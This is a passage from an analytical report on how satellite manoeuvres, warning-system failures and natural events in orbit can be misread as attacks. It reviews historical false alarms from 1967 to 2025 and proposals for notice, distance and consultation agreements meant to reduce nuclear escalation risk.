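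Chinese state media did not see the exercise as defensive. In *Foreign media: "Star Wars" has begun* (2026), a broadcast item carried by Ifeng, the military commentator Wei Dongxu accused the command of playing word games to hide an offensive purpose. He said the Americans were practising how to monitor and damage other countries' satellites with the X-37B spaceplane and "killer satellites". The official account mentions neither weapon. Tan (2026), in a Xinhua analysis of the exercise, describes a security dilemma in which other states build countermeasures for the same reasons the United States gives, and the United States then sees those countermeasures as new threats. State media are not the Chinese command, and much of Wei's reading may be propaganda, but it shows how an exercise meant to improve survival can be presented as a rehearsal for attack.

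The United States has also practised interception. The satellite Rocket Lab launched at short notice in June 2026 was part of a mission called Victus Haze. *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission* (Dinner, 2026) describes it as the Space Force's first tactical intercept of a target in orbit. Both spacecraft belonged to American companies that had agreed to take part.

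US Space Command said in April 2026 that Russia's co-orbital anti-satellite weapons were operational. US officials had previously called them probable prototypes. Russia's defence ministry has described such satellites, including Cosmos 2542, as inspectors. The public evidence is the satellites' behaviour, which includes releasing smaller objects at high speed. This behaviour fits a weapon better than an inspector, but it does not show that Russian units are ready to use such weapons.

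Several other countries are planning satellites that guard satellites, often called bodyguards:

- France announced the idea in 2019, when its defence minister, Florence Parly, said that if its satellites were threatened, France intended to blind those of its adversaries, possibly with lasers on small patrol satellites. It has since been developing demonstrators for both GEO and LEO.
- Germany said in 2025 that it planned "guardian" satellites, after complaining that Russian satellites were following two that its armed forces use.
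- India was considering bodyguard satellites, Bloomberg reported in September 2025, after a neighbouring country's satellite passed within about 1 km of an Indian one in 2024.

A bodyguard could carry cameras, a jammer, a laser or nothing but fuel, and outsiders would often be unable to tell which.

### How SIPRI rates an attack

Raju proposes four parameters for judging how escalatory an attack on a space system would be: target, capability, effect and consequences. The most dangerous target is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A nuclear detonation or a physical strike would alarm governments more than jamming or a cyberattack. The effect may be temporary, permanent or, as with debris, indiscriminate. The consequences are the harm to civilians and the environment, such as when false navigation signals mislead aircraft.

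The parameters give no weights, so they cannot rank a brief jamming of a warning satellite against the destruction of a weather satellite. Raju offers them as a starting point and says that the political context can change the result. They also work best when the victim knows what happened. In the two cases that follow, a government has to fill in several of them by guesswork:

| Parameter | A bodyguard closes on an inspector | A warning satellite falls silent |
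|---|---|---|
| Target | An inspector, perhaps next to a warning satellite | NC3, the most sensitive target |
| Capability | Unknown: jammer, laser, camera or none | Unknown: failed part, debris or cyberattack |
| Effect | None yet | Total loss, perhaps permanent |
| Consequences | None for civilians | Little for civilians, but a gap in missile warning |

### A bodyguard mistaken for an attacker

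Suppose country A sends an unannounced inspector satellite to photograph one of country B's warning satellites in GEO. B's software gives the approach a high score. Raju notes that an unannounced approach to an NC3 satellite can look like a threat to the nuclear system itself.

B responds by sending a bodyguard, a task that *Space Warfighting* calls escort. Military planners distinguish point defence, in which the bodyguard stays beside what it protects, from area defence, in which it covers a wider region and can meet an intruder further out. Area defence gives more time to stop a real attack, but the bodyguard has to fly towards A's inspector.

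A's analysts now see what B's analysts saw. If the bodyguard moves from 1,800 km away to 150 km, the minimum time it needs to hit the inspector with a 500 m/s burn falls from about an hour to five minutes. The game-theory score of He and colleagues would be 60/65, or 0.92, about the same as for the Russian satellites near USA-245. The score is bound to be high, because a bodyguard that can stop an attacker must also be able to attack.

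If B has announced that it keeps weapons in orbit but has not described them, A's analysts will also start from a higher base rate, so they will find the same alarm much more credible.

A could withdraw its inspector. If its commander believes that the bodyguard is about to attack, he could instead jam the bodyguard or dazzle its sensors, a limited and reversible act that A would regard as self-defence. B would take the jamming as confirmation that the inspector was hostile from the beginning. Because jamming is a hostile act, B's doctrine allows it to counterattack without judging A's intent. Neither government planned to fight, and each can show its public a sequence of events in which the other moved first.

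This chain would break if A announced its inspection, or if B kept its bodyguard in point defence, moved the warning satellite or telephoned A. Some of these choices conflict with other aims. An operator that announces its movements, for example, gives up the unpredictability that Whiting wants. The chain is probably easiest to break at the jamming, because until then both sides have only moved their own spacecraft.

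### A dead warning satellite

The other route can occur without a foreign spacecraft nearby. For example, an early-warning satellite might stop transmitting during a crisis between two nuclear powers because its power unit failed, and identifying the cause may take weeks.

Blinding the warning system is an obvious opening move for a state that plans a nuclear strike, so its leaders have to ask whether one has begun. The answer depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Assume that a country has six such satellites and that each fails without warning once in 20 years. Some satellite in the group then fails on about one day in 1,200. Assume also that an attacker would silence exactly one satellite first in half of all strikes. The chance that the silence signals an attack is:

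0.5 × b / (0.5 × b + 1/1,200)

Here b is the chance, judged before the failure, that a strike would begin that day. In calm times b might be one in a million, and the result is 0.06 per cent. In a severe crisis leaders might put b at one in 1,000, and the result for the same failure is about 38 per cent.

The assumption of one half is a high estimate, because silencing one satellite out of six would leave most of the system working. If an attacker would silence only one satellite in just one strike in 20, the crisis figure falls to about 6 per cent. Losing two satellites on the same day would be much more worrying, because two independent failures would coincide only about once in 10,000 years. Analysts would have to look for a common cause, which could be an attack, but also a solar storm, a bad software update or a fault at a ground station that serves both.

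Leaders who think an attack is unlikely may still raise the alert level of their nuclear forces, because they have lost part of their warning system and want more bombers or submarines out of reach. The other government, knowing it did nothing, sees an unexplained alert and raises its own. A second ambiguous event, such as a faulty radar reading, would then come when both sides expect the worst.

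Several more things would have to go wrong before a government used nuclear weapons. Ground radars would have to show missiles that did not exist, or leaders would have to strike without such evidence. The decrees and reviews quoted above say that a government might consider using nuclear weapons after an attack on its warning system, but none commits it to using them. The more likely result is a dangerous alert that ends when no missiles arrive.

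### Why the record is calmer than the doctrine

States have so far tolerated a great deal in space. The cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 cut off users in several European countries. Several governments blamed Russia, but none responded with force. In 2024 Finnair paused flights to Tartu, Estonia, because of interference with satellite navigation that many experts attributed to Russia. Diplomats and regulators handled that too. Russia threatened commercial satellites in 2022 but has not destroyed any. Raju points out that no state has ever physically struck another state's satellite.

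American, Russian and Chinese satellites have inspected one another for years, and the public responses to these close approaches have also been complaints. After the Russian satellites came near USA-245 in 2020, the head of the Space Force criticised Russia in the press. Cosmos 2612 left after spending 41 hours beside a satellite whose owner supplies a country at war with Russia.

Governments have good reasons for this restraint. Jamming and inspections do not directly kill anyone, they usually stop, and the victim can often work around them. Retaliating against a satellite could create debris that endangers the retaliating country's own satellites. Leaders also have many options short of force, and interference with a satellite rarely justifies a war. Doctrine describes what armed forces prepare for, which includes many actions their governments never order.

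The record is more reassuring when it contains more similar cases. If there have been 100 uninvited close approaches and none led to fighting, the rule of three implies that the chance of fighting per approach could be as high as about 3 per cent. There are thousands of cases of jamming, so the chance that a single episode leads to war must be tiny. There is no known case of a nuclear warning satellite being lost without explanation during a crisis, and the jamming record cannot be used to estimate that risk. Most of the tolerated acts were mild on SIPRI's parameters.

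A crisis also affects every step in a chain of events at once. If the bodyguard route has five steps, and each has a one in five chance of happening after the one before, all five happen about once in 3,100 tries. If tension raises each chance to three in five, they happen about once in 13. These numbers are invented, but tripling five chances multiplies their product by 243, so a long run of harmless incidents in calmer years is weak evidence of how incidents would turn out during a war scare.

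Raju warns that tolerating frequent attacks carries its own risk, because states that see no response may conclude that such attacks are permitted. They may then try the same kind of attack on a satellite that its owner values more, without knowing what the owner will tolerate.

The nearest thing to a real test came in May 2024, when Ukraine used drones to attack two ground-based early-warning radars that serve Russia's nuclear deterrent. American officials were worried and cautioned Ukraine. Russia's nuclear policy already listed attacks on such important facilities as possible grounds for nuclear use, yet Russia did not use nuclear weapons or, as far as is publicly known, come close to doing so. This is evidence against the idea that any damage to NC3 quickly leads to disaster. But the conditions were favourable, because Russia knew who had attacked and with what, and Ukraine had no nuclear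 weapons to use in a follow-up attack.

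## Past cases in which events in space were misread

Russia knew who had struck its radars in 2024, but in the seven cases below a government did not know what had disturbed its warning system, or why a foreign satellite was manoeuvring, and suspected an attack or a rehearsal for one. Four date from the Cold War and now have official or likely explanations. The other three date from 2019 to 2025, and the governments involved still disagree about them.

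### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967 a large group of sunspots flared several times and sent out the strongest radio burst recorded until then. The American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* reports that the burst disrupted radars at all three sites of the US Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, in Alaska, Greenland and England. US officers took the noise for jamming, and bomber crews prepared to take off. Commanders then regarded full-scale jamming of such radars as a potential act of war, according to Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*.

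A rough calculation shows why the noise looked like a powerful jammer. At 606 MHz the burst measured 373,000 solar flux units, or about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts per square metre per hertz. The calculation assumes that the burst was equally strong at the radars' 440 MHz and entered through the side of the antenna, where a large dish may be no more sensitive than a simple aerial with an effective area of 0.037 square metres. The receiver responds to only one polarisation and so accepts half the power, but it would still have picked up solar noise about 170 times as strong as its own noise at room temperature. Because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, that would cut the radar's range to little more than a quarter of normal, even with the beam pointing away from the Sun.

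The error probably lasted hours at most, because the bombers returned to normal alert without taking off. Air Force solar forecasters, who worked beside the warning staff in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, used reports from solar observatories to persuade senior officers that the Sun was the likely cause. If the bombers had taken off, commanders might have struggled to call them back, because the solar storm was also disrupting long-distance radio.

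A learned classifier would have detected a rise in noise at three widely separated radars at once. It might well have attributed the noise to jamming, because jamming also raises the total power and a record solar burst would be stronger than any in its training data. Data on the angle between each radar's beam and the Sun would have helped it more than additional examples of jamming. Knipp and colleagues calculate that the Sun was low in the sky and visible from all three sites. Solar noise had already been mistaken for enemy jamming of radars in the Second World War.

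The same thing happened on 15 July 2002, but with better preparation. Forecasters issued a warning after a strong flare, and staff at a radar site then confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning it had shown several incoming objects that did not exist.

The 1967 storm also affected satellites. Two days after the burst, a cloud of solar plasma reached the Earth and heated the upper atmosphere by 400 to 500 degrees. The military had trouble tracking satellites, and the high point of one research satellite's orbit fell from 403 to 296 km in four days. Some of that fall would have occurred anyway, because the satellite dipped very low on each orbit. A manoeuvre detector that compared every satellite with its predicted path would have flagged many of them, including dead ones.

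### The bright light over the Indian Ocean in 1975

In late 1975 something shone repeatedly into the infrared telescope of an American satellite over the Indian Ocean. The satellite was part of the Defense Support Program (DSP), which watched from GEO for the heat of missile launches. US officials suspected that the Soviet Union was testing a laser meant to blind it. The Pentagon later retreated from that claim and decided that massive gas fires might have been responsible, according to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)*.

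Later retellings often say that investigators traced the light to gas fires, but the Pentagon's conclusion was less certain. Official suspicion seems to have lasted weeks or months. Some people who knew of the incidents did not accept the natural explanation and privately remained suspicious for longer, as The Space Review reports in another article on the period.

By mid-1973 the DSP satellites had detected 1,014 missile launches, enough to train a good missile detector. Such a detector would probably have correctly classified the light as something other than a missile, because a missile moves and burns out within minutes, while a fire stays in one place. But a ground laser also stays in one place, and no training set could have included a confirmed laser attack on a warning satellite.

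A second satellite could have helped distinguish a laser from a fire. A laser beam aimed at one satellite is narrow, so another satellite thousands of kilometres away would detect little of it, but it could detect a fire, which radiates in all directions. The other working DSP satellites watched the Atlantic and the Pacific, so they may not have had the spot in view. A map of gas fields and pipelines would also have helped.

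The suspicion changed American policy even though the Pentagon had backed away from it. The Air Force modified later DSP sensors to resist lasers, and a 1976 directive quoted by Harvard Kennedy School listed "possible laser attacks" among the threats that American satellites should be able to survive. Hardening a sensor threatens nobody, so it was a fairly safe way to respond to an uncertain alarm.

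### The radar at Mount Hebo in October 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, an American radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported a submarine-launched missile with a predicted impact point about 280 km off the Oregon coast. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, joined the emergency call with four or five minutes left. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo written that day, Odom (1979) described how chilling it was to hear the warning centre repeat that it had "high confidence in the system".

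The duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have brought in the defence secretary, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Both facts helped show within minutes that the alarm was false.

The cause took longer to establish. Two days later, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported no sign of a malfunction. He wrote that a Soviet object falling out of orbit could have caused the track, but that further investigation had made this look "less probable". He added that the software should have distinguished such objects from missiles, and he thought the reason might never be known. A year later, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, named a rocket body close to the end of its orbit as the cause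 and expressed no such doubt.

Simple arithmetic shows why both accounts are plausible. If the rocket body was 150 km up, it would have had to descend at an average of 250 m/s to hit the sea within ten minutes, while a decaying object at that height typically sinks by a few metres per second at most. A good radar can easily measure the difference, but Mount Hebo's was an old model due for replacement. At a distance of 1,000 km, the object would also have been only about 4 degrees above the horizon, where a half-degree error in the angle misplaces its height by about 9 km. If an error that large built up during a 30-second track, it would look like a descent of about 290 m/s.

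Objects often fall out of orbit, so a learned detector would have had many examples to train on. Another American warning radar had tracked one a few weeks earlier, also with "high confidence". The measurements would have been the weak point. Anyone who later added this event to a training set would also have to decide whether to label it according to Odom's doubts or the senators' certainty.

Hart and Goldwater also published a count of the warnings the system handled, which is rare in this field. When sensors picked something up, duty officers at four command posts discussed it in a conference. If it still looked dangerous, they called in more senior officers for a threat assessment. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the president.

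| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Over eighteen months, about one in 37 conferences on possible threats led to a threat assessment, and none of the conferences involved an attack. Of the four threat assessments, only the Mount Hebo case concerned an object in orbit. Another followed a real but harmless Soviet missile exercise. The other two began inside the American system. In November 1979 someone fed simulated attack data into the live computer, and in June 1980 a faulty chip generated false reports of missiles.

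### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites received a report of a missile launch in the United States, followed by four more. The software raised its warning from a single launch to a missile attack and automatically sent it up the chain of command. The crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but the satellite image did not confirm a launch. The duty officer, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm.

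Petrov also doubted the warning because he thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new and had produced false alarms before. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* adds that Soviet ground radars showed no attack. This meant little in the first minutes, because the radars could detect missiles only about fifteen minutes before impact, halfway through their flight.

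*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that a commission later found the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs how this could have happened. The Soviet satellites viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on, past the curve of the Earth. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds had to cross a long stretch of air, which absorbed most of it at the wavelengths the sensors used. This viewing angle also delayed detection, because a missile became visible only after it had climbed at least 10 km.

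High clouds weakened this protection because the sunlight they reflected crossed much less air. Near the autumn equinox, the Sun, the clouds over a missile base in Montana and the satellite also lined up, so the clouds reflected sunlight like mirrors. Forden and colleagues say they are guessing that such clouds were present, but the geometry fits the time of the alarm.

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 is the case closest to a failure of modern software, because an algorithm made the first judgement. A learned detector trained on missile plumes and ordinary reflections could easily have made the same mistake. The alarm came near the autumn equinox, and the system had not operated through one since formally entering service in December 1982, although test satellites had flown earlier. Five reports of missiles also looked like stronger evidence than one, but all five had the same cause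 if sunlight reflected off separate clouds in turn.

As part of the remedy, the Soviet Union kept a satellite in GEO from 1984 that watched the same missile fields from another angle, so that sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once. Programmers also rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. By 2000 Russia had more than fifteen years of recordings of natural phenomena to use in designing later systems.

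Podvig considers the danger of nuclear war somewhat exaggerated, although Petrov's decision is often said to have prevented one. He finds no evidence that higher command centres were ready to accept the alarm as real. At that stage they could at most have issued a preliminary command allowing a launch order to pass through the system. Soviet procedure then normally called for waiting until nuclear explosions on Soviet territory confirmed the attack.

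### Cosmos 2542 near USA-245

In late 2019 Russia launched Cosmos 2542, which released a smaller satellite, Cosmos 2543. In January 2020 amateur trackers noticed that Cosmos 2542 had closely matched the orbit of USA-245, an American reconnaissance satellite, and was staying within a few hundred kilometres of it. The US Space Force suspected a threat. In July 2020 Cosmos 2543 released an object at high speed near another Russian satellite, and US Space Command called this a weapon test. Russia said it was inspecting its own satellites.

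Nobody has since shown whether the American reading was right or wrong, so this case cannot be used to measure how long a misreading lasted. The U.S. Space Force still lists a probable anti-satellite prototype from 2019 in an orbit matching that of an American national-security satellite. Russia's explanation accounts for some of the activity but not for the choice of USA-245's orbit. Russia could have chosen that orbit to spy on the American satellite without planning to attack it.

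A detector that scores pairs of satellites would have flagged the approach if it had both orbits. The United States does not publish the orbit of USA-245, so outsiders rely on estimates from amateur observers. Kwon and Yoon's benchmark for PairWatch now includes Cosmos 2542 and 2543 among its eleven real approaches, a label that reflects what Western analysts think of the satellites. If Russia's account were true, the detector would have been trained to raise an alarm at a harmless inspection.

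### Starlink and the Chinese space station

In December 2021 China complained to the UN secretary-general that Starlink satellites had twice come dangerously close to its space station, on 1 July and 21 October. The station had moved out of the way both times. According to China, the first satellite, Starlink-1095, had descended from about 555 km to about 382 km between 16 May and 24 June. The second kept manoeuvring, and China said it could not predict the satellite's path.

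The complaint described a danger to the crew and did not accuse the United States of an attack, but some commentators in Chinese state media suggested that the approaches might have been a test of China's ability to respond. The United States replied early in 2022 that it had found no significant chance of a collision and would have warned China if it had. China answered that it had tried to contact the United States by email and received no reply. The two governments never settled their disagreement in public.

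The descent was probably routine, because SpaceX lowers old satellites before they burn up in the atmosphere. But a descent of 173 km takes about 96 m/s of delta-v, nearly as much as Cosmos 2612 used to match ICEYE-X36's orbital plane. A detector that judged satellites by how far they departed from their usual behaviour would have given both manoeuvres a high score.

A detector trained today would recognise the descent, because SpaceX has since retired many Starlink satellites. A detector trained in 2021 would have had fewer examples of such descents, and almost none near the station, because its first module reached orbit only that April. The timing could also have looked suspicious, since Starlink-1095 began to descend less than three weeks after that launch.

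### The "dogfighting" satellites

In March 2025 Gen. Michael Guetlein, then the Space Force's second-in-command, said that five objects had been manoeuvring around one another in orbit and called this "dogfighting in space". The Space Force explained that he was referring to Chinese satellites in low Earth orbit during 2024. Guetlein interpreted the manoeuvres as practice for operations against other satellites.

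Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, calls such language incorrect and often inflammatory. She argues first that no opponents were involved, since all five spacecraft belonged to China. This argument is weak, because armed forces usually practise with their own equipment, and she notes that "dogfighting" also covers exercises. She also argues that nothing in the manoeuvres showed preparation for combat. This argument is stronger, because the motion fits peaceful purposes too, as with Shijian-21.

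Raju also describes how governments presented their own comparable flights that year. In September 2025 an American satellite approached a British military communications satellite, reportedly to inspect it, and in December France and the United States flew two of their spacecraft close together. The governments reported both as successful manoeuvres. Without a similar public explanation for the Chinese satellites' flights, American officials described them with a term from air combat.

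Raju's correction appeared more than a year after Guetlein's remark, and the Space Force does not seem to have withdrawn the description. A learned detector would have recorded five satellites repeatedly approaching one another and separating, which is unusual and worth examining. Its training data would have included few groups of five. If researchers had used official descriptions as labels, it would have learned to classify the Chinese flights as combat practice and the American, British and French ones as inspections.

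### Which lessons carry over

False warnings of missile attack ended quickly because people could soon check whether missiles were coming. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* compares four nuclear false alarms. Each probably lasted less than ten minutes, and three ended when satellites showed no attack. Even without satellites, a warning would be proved false if no missiles arrived when expected. An approach by a foreign satellite is harder to rule out as a threat, since a satellite that has not attacked after a month may still do so. The disputes over USA-245 and the Chinese satellites have therefore lasted for years.

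Cross-checking also works less well in orbit. Hart and Goldwater describe how the American warning system relies on two kinds of physical evidence, the heat of the rocket engine and a radar track of the object. A fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. A second radar or telescope can confirm that a suspicious satellite moved, but both measure only motion, and the disagreement is usually about why it moved.

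Petrov's reasoning also works poorly for events in orbit. He could dismiss a warning of five missiles because a real attack would have involved hundreds. An attack on one satellite may need only one other satellite, so the small scale of an event in orbit is not evidence of a false alarm.

Serious errors seem to come soon after a system enters service or changes. In 1960, a radar in a newly built American early-warning network registered the rising moon as a missile. The solar burst of 1967 came eight days after the military accepted an upgrade to the warning radars as fully operational, and the Soviet satellites had been in formal service for nine months at the time of the 1983 error. These three cases were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot prove a pattern, but a simple explanation is that a new sensor has not yet been exposed to every natural event that can cause a false alarm.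 The same is true of a detector trained on a few months of data from a new radar.

Simulated data has also repeatedly been mistaken for real data, as in the American alarm of November 1979 and two Soviet incidents. In January 1978 a Soviet commander showing a visiting party official how his radar worked ran the live computer in training mode, which sent an alarm about a Chinese missile attack to every higher command centre. Headquarters cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979 a Soviet system treated a missile track meant for calibration as real. Developers of satellite-warning software now create thousands of artificial hostile approaches for training, and they will have to keep those records out of the live feed.

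Distrust helped prevent disaster in several Soviet cases. Podvig reports that operators knew the warning system was unreliable and discounted its alarms. In the mid-1970s a malfunction ordered about thirty missile-force command centres to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. Software that is usually right could weaken this distrust, although the long run of false alarms from today's satellite trackers may preserve it.

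Retiring old warning satellites can also create ambiguity. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the US Space Force retired the last two DSP satellites in September 2026, after they had taken part in US Space Command's manoeuvre exercise. They left their usual positions for a higher disposal orbit in the same month that the United States announced weapons in orbit. It would have been reasonable for a foreign pattern-of-life detector to flag these moves, even though the satellites were being retired.

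### What the historical record leaves out

Most of the known cases ended well and were later explained. They exclude misreadings that governments still keep secret and any real attacks that investigators wrongly attributed to accidents. The 1975 illuminations could conceivably have been such attacks, as could unexplained satellite failures such as those of Olympus and Telkom-1. Studying only false alarms therefore makes suspicion look more mistaken than it may have been.

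Much of the evidence became public late. The Soviet alarm of 1983 stayed secret until the early 1990s, and the US government declassified Odom's memos in 2013. The fullest account of the 1967 storm appeared in 2016 and draws partly on the memories of officers involved and on online tributes to the head of the forecasting unit, who had died the year before. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that no detailed accounts exist of what each American bomber base did that day.

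Podvig calls the Soviet record "fragmentary and incomplete", because almost no documents about accidents are available and historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. No comparable body of published work exists on Chinese false alarms, so it is impossible to say whether China had fewer of them or has kept them secret.

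Even well-known accounts can change. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile launched from an American submarine. Forden, Podvig and Postol wrote in 2000 that President Boris Yeltsin had taken part directly in assessing the alarm. Yeltsin himself had claimed that he used his nuclear briefcase during the incident, but by 2025 Podvig thought he probably had not, citing evidence that officials had demonstrated it to him the next day.

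The record also rarely includes the ordinary alarms needed to calculate an error rate. The American counts for 1979 and 1980 are an exception, but they are incomplete because the warning command kept no records before June 1980 of false messages caused by its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen thought these occurred two or three times a year. For satellite manoeuvres, no government publishes how many alarms its analysts examined, how many they judged hostile, or how often they changed their minds.

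## Which agreements could prevent a misreading

Governments could agree on ways to make misreadings rarer even without knowing how common they are. Some proposals would reduce the number of unexplained events, some would help two governments explain an event while it is happening, and others would remove the weapons that make a foreign satellite frightening. Few of these proposals have become law. Raju notes that states have no explicit duty to announce a close approach or to keep their distance from one another's satellites, and have never formally defined "rendezvous" or "proximity operation".

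### Notice before a manoeuvre

Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) lists prior notice of launches, manoeuvres and close approaches among the voluntary steps that states could take. The foundation also suggests using the existing channel under Article XI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, through which states inform the UN about their space activities as far as is feasible and the UN passes the information on. Samson and West (2025), in *Space Security in Geneva*, report that Türkiye has suggested notification and consultation for high-risk manoeuvres. According to its space agency, PhilSA (2026), the Philippines regards timely notice of "aerospace flight activities" as something states already owe one another, because the Outer Space Treaty requires them to act with due regard for others' interests.

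Notice of manoeuvres would help most with false alarms, since analysts could close an alarm by comparing the satellite's new path with the announced one. In the earlier example, one event in 10,000 is hostile and only about 1 per cent of a detector's alarms are real. If operators announced 95 per cent of harmless manoeuvres, a million events would leave about 500 unexplained false alarms instead of 10,000. The 95 real alarms would remain, so 16 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. An attacker could send a false notice, but its satellite would then have to follow the announced path, and any departure from it would be a warning.

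Armed forces have a good reason to refuse to announce every manoeuvre in advance, since unpredictable movement helps protect a satellite from attack. They might accept a narrower duty, such as announcing only approaches to other states' satellites, or explaining a manoeuvre an hour after making it. An explanation at that point would reveal little that foreign trackers would not discover within a day, and it would still reach most analysts before they finished assessing any alarm the manoeuvre had raised.

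States already announce many rocket launches. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. States that subscribe to the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct also announce space launches. China does not subscribe to the code, but it has a bilateral launch notification agreement with Russia.

Notification agreements do not always work well. China and the Philippines agreed in January 2023 to set up a notification system for rocket launches, but Raju reports that Chinese debris has kept falling in Philippine waters. In August 2025 the Philippine government was still asking for better notice of where the debris would land.

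A notice also has to reach the people who monitor the tracking data. Norway had told Russia in advance about the research rocket that alarmed Russian radar crews in January 1995, but the message never reached them. Tracking software could avoid that failure by checking a shared list of notices before raising an alarm. Article XI sets no format or deadline for notices, so states would have to agree on both.

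### Distance and consent

The right minimum distance between satellites depends on the orbit. In GEO, operators typically keep a satellite within a box 0.1 or 0.2 degrees of longitude wide, which is about 74 or 147 km. With a 50 km limit, satellites in adjoining boxes could break the rule by accident, so neighbours would need exemptions. An inspector satellite that stopped at 50 km and then closed at 20 m/s would arrive in 42 minutes, so the rule gives useful warning only if someone is tracking the satellite closely.

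Satellites in low Earth orbit pass one another all the time. A satellite that crosses at 10 km/s spends at most ten seconds within 50 km of another, whereas Cosmos 2612 stayed within 5 km of ICEYE-X36 for more than 41 hours. A limit on time spent nearby would separate these cases better than a limit on distance alone. States might agree that their satellites will not spend more than ten minutes within 50 km of a foreign satellite without permission. That rule would cover a satellite that shadows another, but not an attacker that strikes from a crossing orbit.

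The nearest precedent, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, sets no numerical limits. It requires a ship watching another to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and it bars crews from simulating attacks by aiming their weapons at the other side. In 2021 the US defence secretary similarly told American forces to maintain "safe separation" in orbit without defining it. Vague rules like these are easier to agree to, but software cannot check whether they are being followed.

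Secure World Foundation wants states to refrain from all close approaches that are "non-consensual and uncoordinated". The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) has drafted language on uncoordinated approaches, and Pakistan has proposed principles on them that could go into a treaty or a voluntary code, according to VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026).

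A consent rule works only if it is clear who can give consent, but companies own many of the satellites at risk, and observers could not agree on which part of ICEYE owned ICEYE-X36. The more serious objection is that the United States, Russia and China all learn from inspecting foreign satellites. Inspection may be the only way to find out whether a satellite carries a weapon, so a strict consent rule would make a weapons ban harder to enforce.

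Governments could instead allow one satellite to inspect another without the owner's consent, provided the visitor announces the inspection, keeps a fixed distance and stays for a limited time. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets a member demand an inspection of another's territory at short notice, though no member has ever done so. Announcing an inspection in orbit would remove most of the surprise that could set off a confrontation between an inspector satellite and a bodyguard satellite.

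VCDNP's paper also includes draft measures on two narrower sources of suspicion. Under one, states would check that an object released from a satellite did not endanger other spacecraft. This would apply to events like the Russian release of 2020, which Washington called a weapon test. Under the other, states would make sure that their lasers did not harmfully interfere with other satellites' optical sensors. Neither draft asks states to give up weapons, which should make both easier to accept, but a state could follow both and still have the means to attack.

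### Talking while the cause is unknown

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty already requires a state to consult before it goes ahead with an activity if it has reason to believe that the activity would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other states' peaceful uses of space. A state that fears interference from another state's plans may request consultation. The United States, Russia and China are all parties, so they would not have to negotiate a new agreement.

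The duty to consult under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty is weak in a crisis. The state planning an activity judges whether interference is likely, nothing obliges a government to answer a request for consultation within a given time, and the article concerns planned activities more than events already under way. No state is publicly known to have invoked it formally. When China complained about Starlink satellites near its space station in 2021, it relied on Article V, which covers dangers to astronauts.

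Diplomats have tried to agree on what Article IX requires in practice. At UN talks in July 2025, Russia called such interpretation an unacceptable "revision" of international law, and China wanted to discuss what is legal or illegal rather than what is responsible. According to Samson and West, Britain, Austria and the Netherlands answered that interpretation is a normal part of legal practice, and that the risk of miscalculation will grow without shared definitions. The second argument is hard to refute, because a duty to consult about harmful interference does little to help an analyst if the two governments disagree about whether 41 hours beside a foreign satellite counts.

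The most specific agreement on warning systems is the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971. Under Article 3, each must notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or related communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war between them. Article 4 requires each country to give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory towards the other. The agreement has no end date, and neither Washington nor Moscow has announced that it is leaving.

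Early-warning satellites are plainly part of a missile-warning system, so Article 3 covers them even though it does not mention satellites. It would apply to a repeat of the 1967 radar noise or the 1975 light if that raised the risk of war, and to a warning satellite that went silent in a crisis if its owner suspected interference. But the owner would then have to tell the suspected attacker that its warning system had a gap. Each side also decides for itself whether the risk is high enough, and China is not a party.

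A related protection lapsed in February 2026, when the New START treaty expired. The treaty barred the United States and Russia from interfering with the "national technical means", chiefly satellites, that each used to check the other's nuclear forces. The two governments could renew that ban separately from any limits on warheads, and could extend it to early-warning satellites, which the treaty did not name.

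The 1971 agreement relies mainly on the direct line between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, for urgent messages. In the earlier example, a warning satellite falls silent in a severe crisis and leaders put the chance of an attack at 38 per cent. A denial hardly changes that figure, because an attacker would deny it too. Leaders learn more if the other government offers its own tracking data or agrees to a joint inspection. If innocent governments would make such an offer nine times in ten and attackers one time in ten, an offer lowers the chance of an attack to about 6 per cent. Even without an offer, the caller can explain why an alert may be coming, so the other government is less likely to mistake the alert for preparation to strike.

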